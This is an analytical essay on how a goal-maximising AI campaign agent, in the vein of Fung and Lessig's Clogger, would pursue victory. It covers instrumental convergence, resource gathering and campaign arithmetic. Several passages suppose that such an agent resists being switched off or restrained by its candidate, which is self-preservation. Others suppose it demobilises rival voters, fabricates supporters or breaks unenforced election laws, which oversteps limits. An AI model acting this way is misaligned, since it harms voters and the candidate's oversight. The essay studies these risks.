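# What a faithful AI agent told to win an election would do

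## The thought experiment of an AI told to win an election

Clogger is an imagined AI system that runs a political campaign with the sole objective of making its client win the election. Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, both at Harvard, invented it in 2023 in an essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. Scientific American reprinted the essay, lightly edited, as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. In the scenario, a campaign buys a service, asks it for a victory, and wins. This involves neither a foreign power nor a machine with plans of its own, whereas worries about AI and elections often centre on forged videos or foreign propaganda.

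AI researchers would call such a system an agent, meaning that it plans and acts over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the candidate or the campaign. An agent is faithful if it pursues the goal its principal gave it and has no competing goal of its own. What would a faithful and highly capable agent do when a candidate tells it to win? Much of the answer is familiar, since human campaign staff receive the same order every election year. The rest depends on what changes when a machine carries out the order and how literally the machine takes it.

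### How Clogger would work

Fung and Lessig's Clogger would combine three techniques. First, a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would write separate texts, emails and social media posts for each voter. This is an extreme form of microtargeting, which uses data about a small group or one person to choose or write a message for them. Second, reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trial and error from feedback, would improve the messages. For example, Clogger might send ten versions of a text about rents, see which was most persuasive, write more like it and try again. Third, Clogger would take each voter's replies into account, so it would hold conversations with millions of people at once throughout the campaign.

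The learning step is difficult because ballots are secret. Official records in the United States show whether a person voted but not for whom, and the election result arrives only once, after the last message has gone out. Clogger would have to learn from substitutes such as replies, clicks, donations and polls, and a message that does well on those may win few votes.

The objective also doesn't specify how Clogger should win votes. Fung and Lessig expected it to use strategies that no human campaigner would have considered, without anyone knowing which ones it was using. It might send the rival's likely voters a stream of material about sports or entertainment to bury the political messages they receive. It might run off-putting advertisements, such as ones for incontinence products, at the same time as the rival's. It might manipulate people's social media groups so that their friends and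 family seem to support its client.

They added that Clogger would have no regard for truth and no way of knowing what is true. The second claim is out of date. People who monitored chatbots during California's 2026 primary found that models with web search picked up breaking news about the race within hours, according to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026). But Clogger would still have no regard for truth, because an agent that cares only about votes has a reason to be accurate only where inaccuracy would cost it votes.

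Fung and Lessig worried most about what the election result would mean. If one side bought Clogger, the other would have to buy a rival machine, which they called Dogger, and the client with the better machine would win. Speeches, ads, voting and counting would go on as usual, but the content that decided the race would have come from a system with no political ideas. In the version that Local News Matters carried, they write that "likely no one would really know" why the winner had won. They doubted that campaigns would voluntarily give up such machines, so they suggested privacy law, regulation by election commissions, and labels telling voters that a machine wrote the message.

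It is unclear how much Clogger would differ from present campaigns, since hired consultants also care mainly about winning and voters have long chosen candidates for reasons other than policy. Critics of alarm about AI in elections take this argument much further. But Clogger only sends messages, while an agent as defined above can also spend money, write software and give instructions to staff, so an order to win affects every part of the campaign.

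### Three readings of "faithful"

An order to win leaves most things unsaid, and there are at least three ways of being faithful to it.

On the goal-maximising reading, the agent takes the instruction literally and picks the actions that most raise the chance of victory. Law and honesty matter only when violating them would lower that chance. The agent would consider forging a letter a good idea unless exposure would probably lose more votes than the letter wins, or a court would void the result.

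On the intended-meaning reading, the agent does what the candidate had in mind and avoids anything the candidate would have ruled out if asked. On the lawful-manager reading, it acts as a competent, law-abiding campaign manager would for this candidate, working hard to win, bringing large decisions to the candidate, and refusing illegal instructions.

For a good deal of campaigning the choice of reading makes no difference. The table shows where it does.

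| Action | Goal-maximising | Intended meaning | Lawful manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvass voters, buy ads, answer the press | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertise a popular policy that the candidate opposes | Yes, if it gains votes | No | No, unless the candidate changes position |
| Bury the rival's messages under sports news | Yes, if it works | Only if the candidate would approve | Perhaps, if lawful and the candidate agrees |
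| Invent "typical supporters" and present them as real | Yes, if exposure is unlikely or cheap | Depends on the candidate's scruples | No, by the trade's own standards |
| Break an election law that nobody is likely to enforce | Yes, if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost | Depends on the candidate's scruples | No |

Under the intended-meaning reading, the agent's conduct depends on the candidate's character. It will act crookedly for a crooked candidate and pass up legal tactics for a squeamish one. Under the lawful-manager reading, the agent obeys the law whatever the candidate wants, but its other limits are only as strict as the habits of the profession. Those habits are clear on some points. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants' survey of 213 of its members, found that 91% considered fictional voter testimonials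 with AI-generated faces unethical without disclosure, and 69% did even with disclosure. But the profession's habits might not rule out Clogger, since Fung and Lessig thought consultants could well regard using such a machine as part of their duty to the client.

The Clogger essay states the goal both as maximising the chance of winning and as maximising vote share (a candidate's votes divided by all votes cast for the candidates), so even the goal-maximising reading requires a choice between them. The two can conflict. Suppose a candidate stands at 49%. A cautious plan would bring 49.5% for certain. A gamble, such as a sensational attack on the rival, has four chances in ten of bringing 51% and six in ten of bringing 46%. The gamble averages 48%, so an agent that maximises vote share takes the cautious plan and loses for certain. An agent that maximises the chance of winning takes the gamble,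 so ordering it to win for a trailing candidate amounts to ordering it to take risks.

From here on, "the agent" means one that maximises the chance of winning, unless otherwise stated. This reading gives the longest list of tactics, and any that are illegal or that the candidate doesn't want can then be removed.

### What a campaign does

To find its voters, a campaign starts with the voter file, a database built on official registration records that shows who is registered and in which elections they voted. Analysts add estimates of whom each person supports. Persuasion aims to convert people who would have voted for the rival. Pollsters test the arguments, media consultants turn them into advertisements, and media buyers decide where the advertisements run. Field organisers, volunteers and phone banks do most of the mobilisation, which means persuading supporters to vote when they might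 otherwise have stayed at home.

All of this costs money, which candidates raise in person and through fundraisers who write emails and texts. Press staff seek news coverage, often using material from opposition researchers, who study the rival's record. A treasurer and a lawyer handle the rules on ballot access, contributions and disclosure. The campaign manager divides time and money among all these activities.

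The trade is quite specialised. In the AAPC survey, where members could name several specialties, 41% of the consultants did digital work, 31% bought media, 26% worked with data, 23% did survey research, 13% fieldwork, 11% fundraising, 6% opposition research and 3% legal work or compliance. These figures leave out volunteers and most of a candidate's own staff, so they surely understate fieldwork. Still, they show that a human campaign depends on many separate people, any of whom can object to an instruction or resign over it.

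### How much of the work AI did by late 2026

Consultants took up AI quickly. In March 2026, AAPC found 57% of its members using it at least daily, up from 34% in spring 2025. The share rose from 44% to 64% among Republicans and from 28% to 49% among Democrats, so the Republican lead hardly changed, going from 16 percentage points to 15. With about 96 respondents from each party, a 15-point gap is only just larger than sampling chance could produce, but finding nearly the same gap in two surveys in a row makes a fluke unlikely.

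Higher Ground Labs, which invests in progressive campaign technology, cites larger figures, with 87% of campaigners using AI daily and a Republican lead of roughly 20 points. The 87% probably comes from a poll of 68 campaign professionals. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* gives the wording as daily "or at least several times a week", a much weaker claim. AAPC published a lead of 15 points.

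The small poll is more useful on what people do with the tools. Of the 68 respondents, 77% used AI to increase output, about two-thirds used it for research and news monitoring, and only 23% used it to target voters. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* splits the same answers by party. Republicans were much more likely to generate images, video or audio (61% against 25%), and Democrats were slightly more likely to use AI for research (68% against 58%). With so few people on each side, only the gap in generating images, video or audio deserves much weight.

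Democrats' reluctance is part of the explanation. In spring 2026, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* described Democratic operatives as wary of privacy risks and worried about their jobs. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini. Aparna Raj, a candidate for the Washington city council, goes further and uses no AI tool except the translator DeepL, according to The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI*.

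Using a chatbot every day is very different from delegating work to AI. AAPC asked separately about agents and found that 13% of consultants actively used them in their work, while 38% had tried them. Three-quarters of members used AI for standalone tasks such as asking a question or generating one piece of text. Only 11% called AI a core part of what their firm delivers to clients.

The best-described cases of campaigns going beyond this come from California's June primary. According to Higher Ground Labs, one campaign for governor appointed an AI director, whose volunteers built a canvassing app within weeks; more than 200 people used it to reach over 14,000 doors. A congressional campaign with two engineers built its own platform for canvassing, phone banking, events and analytics. It knocked on over 500,000 doors and placed 1.5 million calls, at about a quarter of the usual cost per call,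 and its staff could use Claude to query the field data in plain language. These counts come from an enthusiast for the technology, and they measure the campaigns' effort, not how many votes it moved.

Campaigns were also beginning to use AI for jobs that involve contact with voters. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were coming, and Republicans were already polling simulated voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns trying out AI in text conversations. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) credits the Pennsylvania congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels with the first conversational AI robocaller, in 2023.

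By the end of November 2026, no candidate had publicly given an AI the whole job of winning an election. The nearest case is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) describes StarkFreedom, which the New Hampshire activist Aaron Day launched in September 2026. The group says AI powers its research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations. It planned to spend up to $2.5 million on third-party candidates in four Senate races, hoping each would draw more votes than the margin between the two main parties and so cost the Republican the seat. However, a person chose that aim, and Day directs the spending, according to Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026).

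Advertising shows the same limit. In *Building a fully automated political ads agency*, Bohrnsen (2026) gave AI models $100 a week to run their own small agencies, partly because human firms still largely controlled budgets, copy and creative direction in real campaigns. The agencies sought newsletter subscribers and did not promote a candidate. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that, after the midterms, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads.

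A campaign may have gone further in private. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that many candidates who use AI tools have not spoken publicly about it. In the poll that Campaigns & Elections covered, only 12% of professionals said they always disclose AI in voter-facing work. Schneier and Sanders expect that the most effective uses of AI in 2026 may not become known until 2027 or later, as the Trump campaign's reliance on digital advertising in 2016 became clear only afterwards.

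### An invented race

All the worked examples that follow use the same invented election. It is a two-candidate contest in the United States, roughly the size of a race for a seat in the House of Representatives. Forecasts put turnout at 300,000 votes. The agent's candidate is behind, 49% to 51%, or 147,000 votes to 153,000. Ten months remain, and the campaign has a budget of $4 million.

The deficit is 6,000 votes. A conversion closes it by two, since the rival loses a vote and the candidate gains one. Mobilisation closes it by one for each extra supporter who votes. So does demobilisation, which means causing a rival's supporter not to vote. If *c* is the number of conversions, *m* the number of extra supporters at the polls and *d* the number of rival supporters who stay at home, the candidate wins when

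2*c* + *m* + *d* ≥ 6,001.

| Route | People whose behaviour changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion only | 3,001 | 150,001 to 149,999 |
| Mobilisation only | 6,001 | 153,001 to 153,000 |
| Demobilisation only | 6,001 | 147,000 to 146,999 |
| 2,000 conversions and 2,001 mobilised | 4,001 | 151,001 to 151,000 |

In this arithmetic, a rival's supporter who stays at home is worth exactly as much as a supporter who turns out. The order to win includes no preference between the two.

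If the campaign spent all $4 million on conversions, it could pay at most $1,333 for each of the 3,001 it needs. If it spent the money on mobilisation instead, the limit would be $667 a vote. A tactic that costs more per vote than its limit cannot win the race alone, however well it works on the people it reaches. Reaching voters may be easier than persuading them. The California congressional campaign's 1.5 million calls would amount to five for every expected voter in this race, and the agent needs to convert one voter in a hundred.

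## Why an order to win creates pressure to gather resources

With $4 million, the agent can spend at most $1,333 on each of the 3,001 conversions it needs. With $8 million, it could spend twice that and afford some tactics that cost too much before. Better data on voters would also help, since fewer calls and visits would go to people who have already decided. So even an agent that doesn't value money or data for their own sake has a reason to get more of both. They are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal.

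The argument that the agent will go on pursuing them has five steps:

1. The agent's goal is to win, and it wins by getting more votes than the rival.
2. Data, money, attention and allies raise the number of votes it can expect.
3. The agent is able to acquire more of them.
4. The goal contains no point at which the agent has enough.
5. So the agent keeps acquiring them.

An agent can be loyal and still gather resources for these reasons. Human candidates reason in much the same way, which is why they spend so much of their time asking for money. But the argument doesn't show how much the agent will acquire or what it will do to get it.

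### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

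The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argues that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he lists are surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

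The first two items on that list could put the agent at odds with the candidate. An agent that the candidate switches off in August can't win in November, and one told in September to go easy on the rival is less likely to win. On the goal-maximising reading of "faithful", the agent therefore has a reason to talk the candidate out of both decisions, putting the order ahead of the person who gave it. On the other two readings, it would accept the new instruction.

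Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, based a six-step argument for catastrophe on the same idea. The argument concerns AI systems that seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives. A campaign agent doesn't need such problems to seek power, because elected office is a form of power and the candidate is asking for it. The candidate also expects the agent to collect money and supporters along the way, and might be surprised only by how much it collects or how it does so.

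*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically. Its model divides the world into regions. An agent acts in each region over a finite number of steps, its actions use up or produce resources, and it cares only about the state of the world at the end. Suppose that one region's state makes no difference to the agent's goal, that the agent can take resources from it without permanent loss, and that those resources make possible a better plan than any it could carry out without them. Then every optimal plan takes something from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, so long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose there.

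The proof is short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that it will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's claim obvious. Still, the model fits an election quite well, because an election has a last step and only the final count matters. The regions that make no difference would include voters' privacy or the health of the local newspaper, wherever these don't affect the vote. The theorem doesn't show that a real agent would be indifferent to them.

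### Three ways to state the goal

A candidate could ask the agent for the largest possible share of the vote, the best possible chance of winning, or a good campaign within set limits. These orders sound alike, but they lead the agent to seek very different amounts of resources.

Maximising vote share is an open-ended goal. More effort and resources would stop being useful only at 100%, which no candidate reaches in a contested race. An agent whose candidate has 60% would look for money to reach 61%, just as it did at 49%, even though the seat is no longer in doubt.

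Maximising the chance of winning is different, because the value of extra votes tapers. Suppose that forecasts of the candidate's final lead have a standard error of 4 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of results fall within 4 points of the forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve and the forecast lead is *L* points, then

chance of winning = Φ(*L* / 4),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. In the invented race *L* starts at −2, and one point of lead takes about 1,500 conversions.

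| Forecast lead | Chance of winning | Added by one more point of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points behind | 31% | 9.3 points |
| Level | 50% | 9.9 points |
| 2 points ahead | 69% | 8.2 points |
| 8 points ahead | 98% | 1.1 points |
| 12 points ahead | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

Going from 2 points behind to 2 ahead raises the chance of winning by 38 percentage points, while going from 8 ahead to 12 ahead raises it by 2.

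However, another $100,000 still makes an agent 12 points ahead slightly more likely to win. If money left over after the election is worth nothing to the agent, it will raise and spend the $100,000. Tapering gains change what it does only when pursuing extra votes has a downside, and under this goal the only possible downside is a greater risk of losing.

A tactic such as secretly collecting voters' private data might have a 95% chance of adding one point to a candidate's lead and a 5% chance of being discovered and reducing it by ten. On average it adds 0.45 points, so an agent that maximises vote share uses it regardless of the polls. An agent that maximises the chance of winning uses it when its candidate is 2 points behind, because the chance of winning rises from 31% to 38%. When its candidate is 8 points ahead, it declines only because the risk to that lead would lower the chance of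 winning from 98% to 95%.

The third kind of order might be to spend the $4 million, use the official voter file and no other personal data, make two visits to each supporter who often skips elections, answer the press, and stop when the polls close. An agent can complete an order like this. Another $1 million would be of no use, because the order includes nothing more to spend it on.

Limits of this sort need careful drafting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that an agent is safe just because it accepts any plan good enough to pass some threshold, since one way to pass is to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without restraint. The campaign equivalent would be hiring an outside firm and not asking how it gets results. A limit on means helps more than a modest target does, but it covers only the means that somebody thought to mention. A campaign can also keep within all its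 limits and still lose 49 to 51, which gives candidates a reason to prefer the other two orders, especially against a rival whose agent has no limits.

Political scientists noticed long before AI that the wording of an electoral goal matters. Aranson, Hinich and Ordeshook, in *Election Goals and Strategies*, compared six objectives that a candidate might have, including the expected vote and the probability that the winning margin exceeds some level, and worked out when they lead to the same strategy. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, found that a party maximising its expected number of seats may behave quite differently from one maximising its chance of a majority. Those results concern human candidates, who can correct a badly stated objective with common sense, whereas a goal-maximising agent would carry it out as stated.

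### What the arithmetic leaves out

Both of the first two orders also omit how the votes were won. A candidate's vote share goes up when the candidate gains votes or when the rival loses them. In the invented race, a change affecting 1,000 people has these results:

| Change | Candidate | Rival | Vote share | Remaining deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147,000 | 153,000 | 49.00% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 extra supporters vote | 148,000 | 153,000 | 49.17% | 5,000 |
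| 1,000 rival supporters stay at home | 147,000 | 152,000 | 49.16% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 conversions | 148,000 | 152,000 | 49.33% | 4,000 |

Mobilisation and demobilisation again have equal effects on the chance of winning. Mobilisation raises vote share by about a hundredth of a point more, but only if the candidate is behind. If the candidate were ahead by 153,000 to 147,000, 1,000 extra supporters would bring the share to 51.16%, while 1,000 absent rival voters would bring it to 51.17%. An agent maximising a leading candidate's vote share would therefore very slightly prefer keeping rival voters at home.

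The agent would choose the cheaper tactic. If getting one more supporter to the polls costs $300 and discouraging one of the rival's costs $200, it would discourage the rival's supporters. One cheap way would be to flood them with sports and entertainment material, as Fung and Lessig imagined Clogger doing. The law treats getting people to vote very differently from stopping them, but a goal-maximising agent would consider that difference only insofar as it affected its chances of winning.

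Converting a rival's voter counts double whether the campaign uses honest persuasion or a false story about the rival, so the arithmetic doesn't favour honesty. Human campaign managers work with the same arithmetic. Many of them would refuse to keep people from voting, but their reasons come from outside the order to win.

### How the agent would divide its budget

Suppose the agent can spend its $4 million on door-knocking and persuasion. The table shows how much each successive million reduces the deficit. The figures are invented, but the diminishing returns are realistic because a campaign wins the easiest votes first.

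| | Door-knocking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Second | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Third | 900 | 600 |
| Fourth | 500 | 300 |

The agent spends each million where it buys the most votes. The first and third go to door-knocking, and the second and fourth go to persuasion. Together they cut the deficit by 6,000 votes, while spending all four million on door-knocking would cut it by only 4,800. If the agent could divide the money more finely, it would keep moving it until the last dollar spent on each activity bought the same number of votes. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to everything a rational system can allocate, including computing time.

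In this example, the best division leaves the race tied at 151,700 votes each. A fifth million would shift the margin by another 900 votes and win the seat. So the agent can also use the rule for dividing a budget to work out what additional money is worth, and whether raising it is a better use of a day than anything else it could do.

*Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* works out how a candidate should divide resources among the states to maximise the chance of an Electoral College majority. It recommends putting more into states that are both likely to be decisive and very close. The recommended strategies closely resemble those of actual campaigns. An AI agent could apply the same rule to individual voters and revise the division every day.

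Following the rule doesn't always mean spreading money around. *Voter Priming Campaigns* (Shaki, Aumann and Kraus, 2024) models parties that spend money to make voters give more weight to particular issues. With two parties, the model has a stable outcome in which each party spends on a single issue.

Timing also matters, because some spending makes later spending more productive. Suppose a data project costs $400,000 and cuts the price of every later vote by a fifth. If the campaign buys it on the first day, the remaining $3.6 million buys as many votes as $4.5 million would have without it. If the campaign waits until it has only $1.5 million, the remaining $1.1 million buys as many votes as $1.375 million would have, so the campaign would have been better off without the project. The campaign breaks even if it has $2 million left when it buys the project. The same reasoning applies to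 fundraising, software and recruiting volunteers. Omohundro concluded more generally that rational systems prefer to acquire resources quickly, since they can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

Persuasion works the other way round, because its effects fade. Acharya, Grillo and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Campaign Spending*, modelled two candidates who divide their budgets over time while their relative popularity drifts back towards its usual level. Using data from US elections between 2000 and 2014, they estimated that leads shrink by well over 50% a week. At 50%, a lead gained four weeks before polling day would shrink to about 6% of its size by the vote. They inferred the rate from when campaigns spent their money, assuming that the campaigns timed it well, so it is better evidence of what campaigns believe about decay than of how fast voters forget.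 Their model also implies that each candidate spends in proportion to the available budget, so a candidate with half the money can't make up for it with better timing.

The agent in the hypothetical race would therefore spend its first months on data, donors and software, and wait until the last weeks to spend most of its persuasion budget. To an observer in the spring, gathering resources would look like its only goal.

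### From useful to pursued

Most of the philosophical criticism has targeted the step from saying that resources would help an agent to saying that the agent will acquire them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual statement of the thesis mixes up claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent reach its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, and a much stronger one, which arguments for catastrophe need, is that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

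Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the pursuit would take and the odds of success, as well as on the value of having it. Being a billionaire would be useful to most people, for example, but few try to become one because the attempt would take years and probably fail. In a campaign, a famous ally is therefore worth courting only if the courtship gains more votes than it loses, and a donor whom voters dislike may not be worth having.

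Thorstad thinks the mathematical results don't close this gap. The best known is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It concerns an agent choosing between a path that leads to many possible future states and one that leads to a single permanent state, such as being switched off. Across all possible shuffles of the values that the agent attaches to the states, the path with more states comes out better in at least half. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents would generally resist being switched off, and conjectured that they would gather resources at the expense of others.

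Thorstad has three replies. First, the theorem deals only with avoiding being switched off, which is different from taking control of people. Second, the threat may be easy to remove. Designers could replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep for ever. By the theorem's own reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour. Third, the shuffles are weak evidence about any actual agent. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her, but that doesn't mean they came close to doing so.

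These replies seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast for agents whose goals nobody knows. They weaken the election argument less, because it starts from a goal the candidate has given the agent. Knowing the goal matters because Gallow finds only three tendencies in agents with random desires: to leave less to chance, to keep their desires unchanged, and to keep more choices open for later. Gathering resources isn't among them.

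But Gallow also describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. That agent has no reason to hoard anything, since hoarding would delay the milk. An agent ordered to win an election in ten months, however, has time to gather resources, and its job isn't clearly done until the votes are in.

The bank-robbery objection is harder to answer. A goal-maximising agent has no scruples by definition, but an AI that a campaign could actually buy may well have some. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best at the time, what it would do as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence of how a model would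 behave in charge of a campaign's accounts, where the doubtful steps are smaller and nobody asks about them. Experiments in which models carry out tasks are a better test.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) also argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, so they show at most that designers must use some judgment. In a campaign, much of that judgment falls to the candidate, who may use very little of it when giving a one-line order to win.

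### When the argument predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence against both critics. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, or more exactly, the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can choose from. Some options enlarge this set in every direction. Any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will almost certainly take such an option, even at a small risk. Gaining general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power comes close to enlarging the set in this way, though Tarsney admits that treating resources like this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

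The agent can always lose the election on purpose, so its options range from certain defeat to the best chance of victory it can achieve. More money raises that best chance, which is the only part of the range that matters to an agent ordered to win.

But most real choices involve trade-offs. A week spent fundraising can't be spent canvassing, and each option rules out something the other allows. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Agents with different goals can value different kinds of power. One that finds nearly every outcome acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that finds nearly every outcome poor wants a better chance at the few good ones. Knowing the goal helps here too. We can't predict from instrumental convergence alone whether the agent would prefer $500,000 or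 the nurses' union's endorsement, but we can if we estimate how many votes each is worth.

Tarsney also says the general argument predicts most when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any goal makes such power attractive. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, the argument may predict fairly little about what any of them will do. A House race is much closer to the second case. The agent faces a rival, reporters, regulators and 300,000 people with their own opinions, and winning would bring only one of 435 seats.

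Carlsmith has since moved in the same direction. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that the 2021 report left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", and proposes comparing an AI's best option that involves seizing power with its best option that doesn't. The choice depends on the odds of success, how bad failure would be, how much the AI dislikes the steps it would have to take, and how well it could do without seizing power. Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers hacking the company's payment system. For the campaign agent, the equivalent might be buying stolen voter data. If the legal voter file is nearly as good, and exposure would lose the candidate 5,000 votes, even an agent without scruples would buy the legal file.

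The agent can acquire resources only if the campaign gives it the means. An agent with a bank account, an advertising account and authority over volunteers can gather a great deal, while one that drafts emails for a person to send gathers nothing directly. Few of the consultants whom AAPC surveyed in 2026 actively used agents, so for most campaigns this step of the argument was still hypothetical. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis and argues that recent criticism does not remove the safety concern but does change "the empirical burden". For campaigns, meeting that burden largely means finding out how many votes each resource is worth.

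### A finite electorate and a fixed election day

Classic discussions of instrumental convergence involve goals with no natural limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An election is limited by the number of voters and the date.

The invented race has 300,000 expected votes, plus some people who could vote but probably won't. As a campaign grows, more of its money goes to people who have already decided or have heard the message before. *The price of a vote* (2017) models candidates who spend money to win over undecided voters on a social network until the money runs out. In the model, the candidate with the larger budget gets more votes, but the poorer one spends more efficiently. So step two of the argument holds, but with diminishing returns. The thousandth dollar matters more than the ten-millionth, and in a single district extra spending eventually achieves almost nothing.

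This limits how much resources are worth, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop before reaching that limit. Even a resource of little value is worth having if the agent gives up nothing it cares about to get it. Other people may well be worse off as a result. The twentieth text message to a voter may win one vote in 50,000 and annoy the other 49,999 people. A goal-maximising agent sends it unless the annoyance loses votes.

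The election date affects some resources more than others, because a resource helps only if the agent can turn it into votes before the polls close. Money may be useful until the final weekend, but a new volunteer organisation that takes three months to build would be no use if started in August or later. Carlsmith illustrates the general point with an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help it in principle, but it may not have time to steal any. Ten months is long enough to gather nearly everything an ordinary campaign does, but too short for projects such as buying up the local press and earning readers' trust.

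Uncertainty also shrinks as election day approaches, because voters have less time to learn anything new. *Mathematical Politics* (2025) considers a candidate with 52% support, who would be almost sure to win if the vote were tomorrow. If the vote were a year away, most people would put the chance not far above even, because voters may learn a good deal in the meantime. If voters were going to learn almost nothing in that year, the candidate would still be almost sure to win.

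Suppose the forecast error in the invented race falls from 4 points to 1 by the final week. A candidate 2 points ahead then has a 98% chance of winning and one 2 points behind has a 2% chance, compared with 69% and 31% at the start. The leader's agent has little left to gain and strong reason to avoid trouble, while the trailing candidate's agent has almost nothing to lose and will try gambles it would have rejected earlier. If the race is level, gaining one point of lead raises the chance of winning by 34 percentage points, up from 10 at the start. The pressure to find money and votes is therefore strongest in the final week, when people have the least time to check how the agent is finding them.

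An agent ordered only to win an election has no use for money or data once the result is final, so it has no reason to keep collecting them after that or to save any for later. It would keep enough for lawyers if it expected a recount. Human consultants hope for work in the next election, so they need donors and volunteers who will still answer the phone. The agent won't need donors after this election, so it can keep asking them for money until their patience runs out.

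Few candidates would want this, and an agent that followed the order's intended meaning would hold back. But the candidate probably wants to win next time as well. A member of the House faces the voters again after two years, and an agent that takes the order to mean "win this seat and keep it" has a goal with no end date. It would then have reason to look after its donors and to keep gathering resources indefinitely.

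## Collecting and using data on voters

The data the agent buys in its first months would help it choose which voters to contact and what to say to them. Data probably wins more votes by helping a campaign identify people it doesn't need to contact than by helping it tailor messages to individuals. There is little evidence that such tailoring works, although public alarm has centred on it.

### What campaigns already hold

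Besides turnout history, a US voter file usually gives each person's name, address and age, and in about 30 states the party they registered with. Companies match each record to commercial data such as phone numbers, home ownership, estimated income and magazine subscriptions. The campaign then adds its own data. For example, canvassers commonly rate each person they speak to from 1, a strong supporter, to 5, a strong opponent.

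No campaign can speak to everyone, so analysts estimate who supports the candidate. They survey several thousand voters, find which traits in the voter file are associated with support, and use the pattern to give every voter a support score from 0 to 100. If the model is good, about 70 of every 100 people with a score of 70 support the candidate. Analysts produce turnout scores the same way, but use official records of who voted instead of a survey.

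Democratic campaigns usually get the voter file through their party and use it in software from NGP VAN. Catalist and TargetSmart supply them with matched data and scores. Republican campaigns rely on Data Trust, which works with the Republican National Committee, or on i360, which belongs to the Koch political network. L2 and Aristotle sell to both sides.

George W. Bush's 2004 campaign had already matched consumer data to voter lists, but the Obama campaigns made the practice standard. In 2008 they gave local volunteers access to a shared national database. In 2012 they employed dozens of analysts and combined their separate records of voters, volunteers and donors. After losing that year, Republicans invested heavily in catching up. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025), first published in 2018, cites four trends that the political scientist Colin Bennett saw behind this growth: integrated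 databases, data from commercial brokers, analysis of social media, and mobile apps that pass the data on to local campaigns. Because of the apps, a House campaign can now use much of the data that only presidential campaigns once had.

Support scores are still guesses, and Greenwood (2026), in *Why You Should Do Away With Fancy Models*, warned smaller campaigns against giving them priority over "hard signals". If a voter with a support score of 65 told a canvasser last week that she is voting for the rival, the campaign should believe her.

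### Predicting who can be moved

A support score shows whom a person probably favours now. The agent needs to know how much a conversation would change that, which is a different quantity:

effect of contact = chance of support with contact − chance of support without it.

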